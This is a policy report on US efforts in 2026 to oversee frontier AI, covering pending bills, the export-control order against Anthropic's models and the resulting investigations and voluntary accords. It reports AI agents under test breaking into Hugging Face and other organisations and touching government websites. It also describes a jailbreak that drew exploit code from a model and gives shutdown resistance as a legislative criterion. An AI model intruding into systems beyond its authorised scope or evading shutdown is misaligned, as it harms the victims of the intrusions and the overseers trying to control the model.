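The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, concerns AI systems already in operation. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. The bill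 applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a more drastic proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The Act would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. If a model had to meet only one of the criteria, the Act might cover existing models, which already help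 with AI research.

| Bill | Who could act | What it would reach | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Training, release and internal use | In House committees since 23 July; sponsors revising it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Use of systems offered to others | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress directly, then a new agency | Training and release | Introduced in both houses in September |
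| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Department of Energy | Release, through compulsory testing | No floor vote |

According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. The sponsors were still revising the bill at the end of November. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

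The penalties in these bills are much heavier than those in state law. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act and $20 million under the Kill Switch Act. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so a company close to a decisive lead might pay the smaller fine and carry on. The FRONTIER Act also allows up to ten years in prison for people who wilfully break an order, which executives would be much less willing to risk than a fine.

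### Federal resistance to state laws

A state AI bill can draw federal opposition even if it wouldn't stop any model. In early 2026 the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. The bill was narrower than California's law in some respects, and it cleared a state House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

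The letter had no legal force, and many state bills fail without federal opposition. But Republican senators had to weigh supporting a modest transparency rule against opposing a president of their own party. Fiefia has since won a seat in the state Senate and plans to reintroduce the bill, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

Federal preemption, in which a federal rule displaces state laws on the same subject, would have a more lasting effect than a letter. In its March 2026 framework, the White House called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *senate republicans press national ai framework to preempt states*. Industry groups add that companies cannot sensibly follow dozens of different rulebooks. CCIA, a tech trade group, counted 1,134 state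 AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that comes from its own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The California, New York and Illinois laws mainly cover these subjects, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names all three laws as targets. An earlier draft limited preemption to three years, but the section as introduced sets no end date. It also appears to take effect immediately, while developers would have at least a year to publish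 their federal safety frameworks, so in the meantime they might have fewer obligations to the public than they do now.

Opposition came from both parties. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, objected to restricting the states. On 19 November Trahan outlined a different version that would make the federal rules a floor, so that states could keep stricter laws, but she had not published the full text by the end of the month. A floor would remove the main objection from people who want strong rules, but also much of what industry hoped to gain from the bill.

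### The votes that a stronger law would need

Ending debate on most bills in the US Senate takes 60 of 100 votes. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats in the Congress that begins in January. A bill that every Democrat supports would still need votes from four Republican senators.

The president could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to join them.

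In September, President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with enough support to pass. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto favours a light law over an ambitious one.

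Congress has overridden roughly 7% of regular presidential vetoes in its history. In January 2021 it overrode Trump's veto of the annual defence bill, which many Republicans were unwilling to lose. Supporters of AI rules could attach them to such a bill, as supporters of chip controls are now doing.

The 60-vote rule also protects state AI laws from federal preemption. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that preemption cannot pass without support from both parties. In July 2025 Republicans tried to place a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1. The vote shows how unpopular it was to leave AI without state rules, but not that 67 senators would vote to restrain a developer.

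The most likely route to a federal law is therefore a bargain in which Democrats get binding rules and Republicans get some preemption. The FRONTIER Act began as this kind of bargain, but the new floor may have upset it.

### Whether binding rules are a good idea

One argument for a statute is that officials will intervene even without one. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), surveys the powers a president could already use. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry, might let the government steer chips away from unlicensed developers, but no administration has used the act's power to allocate supplies since the Cold War. Export controls generally do not apply to software a company has already published, so they offer little help with open-weight models. The memorandum concludes that a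 full system of oversight would need new legislation.

Trump has claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. A separate LawAI commentary warns that using old powers designed for other purposes leaves companies without due process and may be unlawful. The FRONTIER Act would require any federal official, including the president, to use a fixed procedure instead of these powers to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the Act, if officials had justified the June 2026 order to Anthropic on that ground, they would have had to make written findings and face a hearing.

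Binding rules can also protect careful companies. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for the AI Act, warned that competition could push developers to release products before testing them properly. A rule that applies to all developers reduces the advantage of rushing.

Critics reply that technical rules quickly become outdated. California's vetoed SB 1047 originally relied on a compute threshold alone. Opponents pointed out that the threshold would cover more and more ordinary companies as computing became cheaper, so legislators added a minimum training cost. But neither condition measures the software built around a model or the computing used to run it, which Ball and Ramakrishnan also count as sources of a model's power. A threshold can therefore miss dangerous models while covering too many harmless ones.

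The plan to regulate companies by research spending resembles American law on banks and insurers, which regulates the institutions because their products change so fast. The regulator could then examine practices that aren't tied to a particular model, such as how the company protects its research secrets or guards against sabotage by its own staff. The FRONTIER Act partly adopts this idea. Its heaviest duties depend on a company's revenue and spending, but it applies only to companies that have passed the compute threshold, so a well-funded developer with an unusually efficient method could be exempt.

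Another objection is that regulation favours large companies. If complying costs $10 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while one with $100 million spends 10%. Most of these laws address this by exempting smaller companies from the expensive duties. The exemption is fair to start-ups, but it works only while dangerous models remain too expensive for small companies to build. Large developers may still gain if they help to write the standards. Many of them support disclosure and audits, which could mean either that the rules are reasonable or that they cost rivals more.

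The hardest objection to answer is that stronger laws could concentrate power in government. Under the FRONTIER Act, one cabinet member could shut down a company's main product for weeks before a court reviewed the evidence. A president could use that power to punish a developer that had criticised him. The bill requires notice to Congress within three days, and the secretary must justify the order at a hearing if the developer asks. Stronger safeguards would take time that a real emergency might not allow.

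The same arrangement could also leave the power unused. The president can fire the Secretary of Commerce, and the bill says only that the secretary "may" issue an order. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act over a veto, the decision to stop a model would rest with an administration that had opposed having that power.

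## Government orders and investigations in 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force two AI models offline within hours, although Congress has given no official the power to stop an AI model. Officials normally apply export controls to chips, machines and technical data.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using AI to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

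Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. This covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

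Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not check its customers' nationalities in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The government had acted on a report from Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identified Amazon as the unnamed "trusted partner" that officials had mentioned. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

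Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company later ran the same tasks on other models. It reported that less capable ones found the same flaws, and that all eight it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

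### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order to let listed American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* that the exemption included foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

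Lutnick's final letter recorded three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also caused more false alarms during ordinary programming.

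Anthropic then published four broader promises: to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to share information about jailbreaks quickly, to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to help write a voluntary industry standard. It did not concede that Fable 5 had been dangerous. The old safeguards had prompted the Commerce Department's order, but according to Anthropic, testers at the department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

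The department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter did not define either condition, and did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### Whether the order was legal

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies about specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known use of export controls on a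 specific frontier model.

The rule Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that he applied the rule to all foreigners without naming a military-intelligence use. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

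Even if these laws cover the models, it is unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a customer who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not its weights or code. The Commerce Department has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release.

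The department could reply that foreign companies can train a copy of a model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but giving a foreigner that version is still not a deemed export.

The department's case is much stronger against Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights themselves, because that access probably releases the technology. This suggests that the department could slow training at a frontier developer by refusing licences for its foreign researchers, although the American staff could carry on.

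No court decided these questions while the order was in force. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. Members of the House of Representatives had written to the department on 18 June that the action appeared to be a significant new use of export powers (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

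### The order and the five questions

The table applies the five questions from the test of credibility to the June order and to a hypothetical order that uses the same powers to halt a training run.

| Question | The June order on access | An order to halt training |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Amazon tested a public product and reported a problem | The developer holds most of the evidence |
| Legal power | Doubtful, but Anthropic did not contest it | Weaker, because training at home exports nothing unless foreigners handle the technology |
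| Dependence | Anthropic ran the models on servers and could switch off access | The developer could save its work and resume later |
| Will | Enough for 18 days | Untested |
| Time | Hours to take effect, three days after release | Months, if officials know about the run |

The order's greatest strength was that Anthropic depended on the US government and could not ignore it. Anthropic could also withdraw the models because it had never published the weights.

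The government's action was weakest in what officials knew. They had a technical report, but they seem to have acted before anyone checked whether other models could do the same thing. They may also have had secret evidence, but if so, they still lifted the controls 18 days later in exchange for a classifier and some promises.

The order is also evidence that the administration was willing to act against a popular AI product. It had boasted of cutting regulation and had disclaimed mandatory licensing only ten days earlier, yet it disrupted a product that Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use. But the order probably did the administration little political harm, because the two were already in a dispute and the disruption lasted less than three weeks.

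### Whether the order slowed training

The order did not limit chips, data centres or training runs. If it slowed Anthropic's research at all, it did so indirectly. Foreign employees could not use the company's best models for two weeks, and other staff had to build the classifier and deal with the government.

A hypothetical example suggests the size of the first effect. Suppose that foreign nationals made up 40% of Anthropic's researchers, and that losing the models cut their output by a fifth. The company would have lost 8% of its research output for 14 days, or slightly more than one day's work. The true figures could be higher or lower, but only extreme ones would produce a delay of even a week. Switching off the models for customers may also have freed some chips for research.

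The order could have longer-lasting effects. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, suggested that people worried about extinction might welcome the order because it could slow AI development. In the same article, Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, predicted that it would make investors nervous and persuade Chinese-born researchers to go home. These were first-day reactions. Companies might invest less in training if the government pulled models often enough to reduce the expected profit from building them, but one order lasting 18 days is a weak test of that.

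### Voluntary review and GPT-5.6

The voluntary testing scheme in Trump's executive order of 2 June lets developers give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before release, mainly to assess its cyberattack abilities. Officials had 60 days to develop secret benchmarks for deciding which models the scheme should cover.

Mondaq (2026) reports that Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model and worked with officials to reduce the risks. The company still received an emergency order three days after release. Testing before release can miss a jailbreak found later, so the government could reasonably want the power both to test models before release and to issue emergency orders afterward. But even a developer that cooperates fully has no assurance that it can keep selling its model.

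Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI agreed and delayed the full public launch. Sam Altman said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to the broadcaster CNA. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

The White House requested the delay, and no law plainly allowed it to demand one. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so refusing would have been risky. Spencer Fane argues that the threat of export controls makes the voluntary scheme coercive in practice. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, to keep good relations with the government or because it shared some of the concerns, so it is impossible to tell from this case how much the threat contributed.

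In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and member of Trump's new task force on "super intelligence", explicitly threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

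The dispute between Anthropic and the administration began with a $200 million Pentagon contract. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded "all lawful use" of the models.

On 27 February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. Pentagon offices had 180 days to remove its products, and contractors could no longer use them in work for the department.

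Hegseth had issued designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside one of them. The law behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and the judge found that openly enforcing the terms of a contract was not sabotage or subversion. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also found unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

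On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the second law also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract, not Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now penalise any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked.

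On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court did not seem to have ruled on the request by early December.

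The Pentagon has a serious argument that it needs to know the supplier of a model built into its systems will not change how the model works or block a lawful operation. But it could have met that need by ending the contract and choosing another supplier. The designation went further and stopped other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

This case suggests that outside pressure does not always make AI companies more careful. In March, the government punished Anthropic for keeping limits on how people use its model. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the ruling would discourage companies from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. In June, Anthropic was in trouble for restricting its models too little.

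### What the authorities did not know

The government learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak within three days of the model's release, but it knew much less about what was happening inside the companies.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which published the first report of the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

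A regulator relying on OpenAI's reports would have learned nothing about the incident that week, because OpenAI did not know about it either. Incident-reporting laws such as California's have this weakness because the deadline starts when the company discovers the incident. A shorter deadline would not have helped, but regulators could have learned of the incident sooner if outsiders had been able to observe the test themselves or OpenAI had monitored it better.

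Anthropic's incidents took longer to become public. The company disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest test was in April, at least three months before the disclosure.

In September OpenAI disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several US government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's and the Census Bureau's. The public account of these interactions came from OpenAI itself, which said the models had read only public information and had not compromised the systems (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

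Released models have thousands of outside testers, some of whom will alert the government if they find something alarming. Unreleased models are tested mostly by their own developers, who may not notice if a model escapes and may hesitate to disclose it. Officials are therefore likely to hear about a weak safeguard on a finished product sooner than about a dangerous system in development, even though the dangerous system could matter more.

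### Investigations and lawsuits

The incidents did lead authorities to ask questions. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry had been under way for months, according to a *New York Post* report cited in the Associated Press article *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

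In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic legally binding demands for documents. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the commission also planned to demand information from other organisations. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The commission intended to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. By early December the commission did not seem to have announced a finding, a settlement or a lawsuit.

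This investigation could give officials the knowledge they lacked in July, but only after the fact. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests go on to hack somebody. If the FTC proved a violation, it might ask for a model's deletion, as it did with Everalbum, or for a long period of outside security assessments. Assessments of testing practices would come closer to constraining development, because they would apply before a model's release. But the FTC would have to show that careless testing was an unfair or deceptive practice towards consumers, which may be hard because Hugging Face is not a typical consumer.

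Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November under the state's unfair-competition law. He argues that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety and tested powerful models without enough protection. The complaint relies on the Hugging Face attack and alleges others, including attacks on foreign government systems that hold medical information. Bonta is seeking financial compensation and a court order against the practices he considers illegal.

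Two days after that lawsuit, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said she had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies over apparent intrusions into banks by AI agents. A Bulgarian report in 24 Chasa, *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*, notes that an investigation need not lead to charges.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other non-profit organisations brought the most ambitious case. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days before California sued, asking for a halt to further AI development on the grounds that the companies cannot adequately control what they build. Such an order would be restraint in the strict sense, but it seems unlikely, since judges usually fit an order to a proven injury and a ban on all development would cover a great deal of work that has injured nobody. California's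 narrower request, for an order about how OpenAI isolates its agents during tests, has a better chance and could affect development without any new AI law.

### The objection from unchecked power

In an essay on these events, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government has given AI companies more and more duties while leaving its own powers undefined. No statute defines when officials may pull a model, and they do not have to publish their reasons or meet any fixed standard. A president could call a model dangerous because he disliked its political answers. The institute worries especially about free speech, because people use AI to write, argue and find information.

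Anthropic sued over both Pentagon designations and defeated one of them, so the institute exaggerates when it says that a company cannot turn to the courts. Export controls are harder to challenge because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual rules for challenging a federal agency, although a company can still claim that an order exceeds the act or violates the Constitution. Even when a company can sue, an order can do most of its damage before a judge hears the case.

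Anthropic objects to the procedure. It says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also claims that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic's position is partly self-interested, but the company asked for binding rules on all frontier developers even after it had its models back.

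The government can defend acting quickly and in private. If a model could help thousands of people break into computer systems, a public hearing would come too late and might teach attackers the technique. The D.C. Circuit accepted similar reasoning in the Pentagon case when it held that Anthropic could be heard after the designation. Keeping the details from Anthropic is harder to justify, because the company already had the model and needed them to fix it. According to Anthropic's statement, officials gave it nothing specific in writing.

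The suspicion of political motives is hard to prove or dismiss. Trump's advisers had publicly attacked Anthropic for months, and the California court found that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company. But the White House also limited GPT-5.6, though it had no comparable dispute with that model's developer, and officials had a plausible security concern in June. Published criteria would help settle such doubts because outsiders could compare how the government treated similar models from different companies.

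More enforcement may follow, because on 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving advanced AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the founding memorandum also requires the task force to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

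### How far the American cases generalise

One clear case is enough to show that a government can be willing to take a leading model away from its users. Like Grace's list of restrained technologies, it cannot show how often this would happen. The public record may also omit some successful interventions, because a company that changes its plans after a phone call has little reason to disclose it.

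These cases are also not independent trials. They come from one administration within a few months, two of the main ones involve the same company, and OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.6 probably depended partly on what had happened to Anthropic.

Few other governments could issue an order like the one in June. The United States could threaten Anthropic's executives with prosecution because the company is based there. A country without a frontier developer could block a model in its own market, but the developer could keep serving users elsewhere. China has comparable power over its own companies, but much less over any model whose weights they have already published.

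Even in the United States, officials' willingness to restrict access to models does not mean they are willing to restrict training. When Lutnick announced Fable 5's return, he said the review would strengthen American leadership in AI, and Trump has resisted calls to slow development. Officials who regard frontier models as a strategic asset have good reason both to keep them from foreigners and to want American companies to build better ones.

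## Voluntary agreements and pauses by the companies themselves

Frontier developers have made safety promises to governments since 2023, and in 2026 two of them stopped parts of their training. No AI-specific law required the promises or the stoppages. Self-restraint could matter most for training, where outside authorities have the least power, but a company can usually abandon that restraint when it becomes expensive.

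### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect unreleased model weights, to share information about dangers and to report publicly on what their models could do, but none of the commitments limited training.

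Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

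The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, Anthropic second with 80% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The results section of the paper gives this average as 22.9%, but that is inconsistent with the scores it reports for individual companies.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

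A company may have scored low because it published little, even if it kept its commitments. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and there are good reasons to keep security measures secret. Some high scores are also too generous. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, although eight had no models that produced either. The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed what companies did. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but would probably have done so anyway to attract customers.

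At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 defining the level of risk they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company set its own level, and nobody could penalise one that missed the deadline. When February came, Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft.

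### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not break into computer systems.
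2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord covers training, which most AI law does not. But it calls only for companies to monitor training, and none of its four layers specifies a finding that should make a company stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also establishes no common auditor or single testing method, which leaves companies free to choose their own. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this part of the deal a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells such assessments, so she would gain from stricter standards, but an auditor that a company selects and pays does have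 a reason not to upset it.

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, counts 308 words in the accord and finds no deadlines and no consequences for breaking it. It adds that the signatories spent September calling for binding oversight and then signed something weaker. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, Londono considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. The accord does not apply to companies that have not signed it, including Microsoft and Amazon, which both joined the 2023 commitments.

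The government has since tried to make the accord more specific. On 15 October the White House's AI task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for its work, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). The task force also asked the president's science advisers to report on AI risks, including how to keep models under control. On 3 December its members met the signatories and announced some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

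| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

None of these dates had arrived by early December, so it was too soon to judge compliance. The dates cast doubt on one of AI Central's criticisms, that every signatory already had all four layers. Companies that already had them would hardly need until the end of the year to form a team and hire an auditor.

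### Whether breaking a promise is illegal

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the FTC. Yet the FTC is the agency most likely to treat a broken promise as an offence, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers.

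In deception cases, the FTC compares a company's statements with its conduct. Mondaq's *What The Platform Says. What The Platform Does* gives the example of MoviePass, which advertised a subscription that let people see one film a day. The FTC alleged that the company invalidated the passwords of 75,000 heavy users on the pretext of suspicious activity. An AI company could face similar allegations if it told customers that an outside auditor had approved its controls when none had.

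This approach also avoids the need to prove harm. In 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, opposed penalising Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, recalls Ferguson's argument that an unfairness case requires proof of substantial injury. In a deception case, the commission would only have to show that a company's claim was likely to mislead consumers about something that affected their choices.

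But the accord is a weak basis for an FTC deception case. It describes what companies "should" do, and it is hard to prove that a company never meant to "aim" for something. A company could also openly withdraw its promise, and it would then no longer be deceiving anyone. If the FTC did win, it could obtain an order requiring the company to change its operations and accept continuing outside monitoring, which would constrain the company much more than the accord does.

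In an interview, WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, called the voluntary commitments "laughably toothless" and questioned whether the agency would seriously investigate executives who have lunch with the president. Two weeks later, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic binding demands for documents. This is some evidence against her view, though the demands don't commit the agency to further action.

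### Testing by government institutes

Developers also let government institutes test some models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, does this in the United States, and the AI Security Institute does it in Britain. Neither can demand access to a model or block its release.

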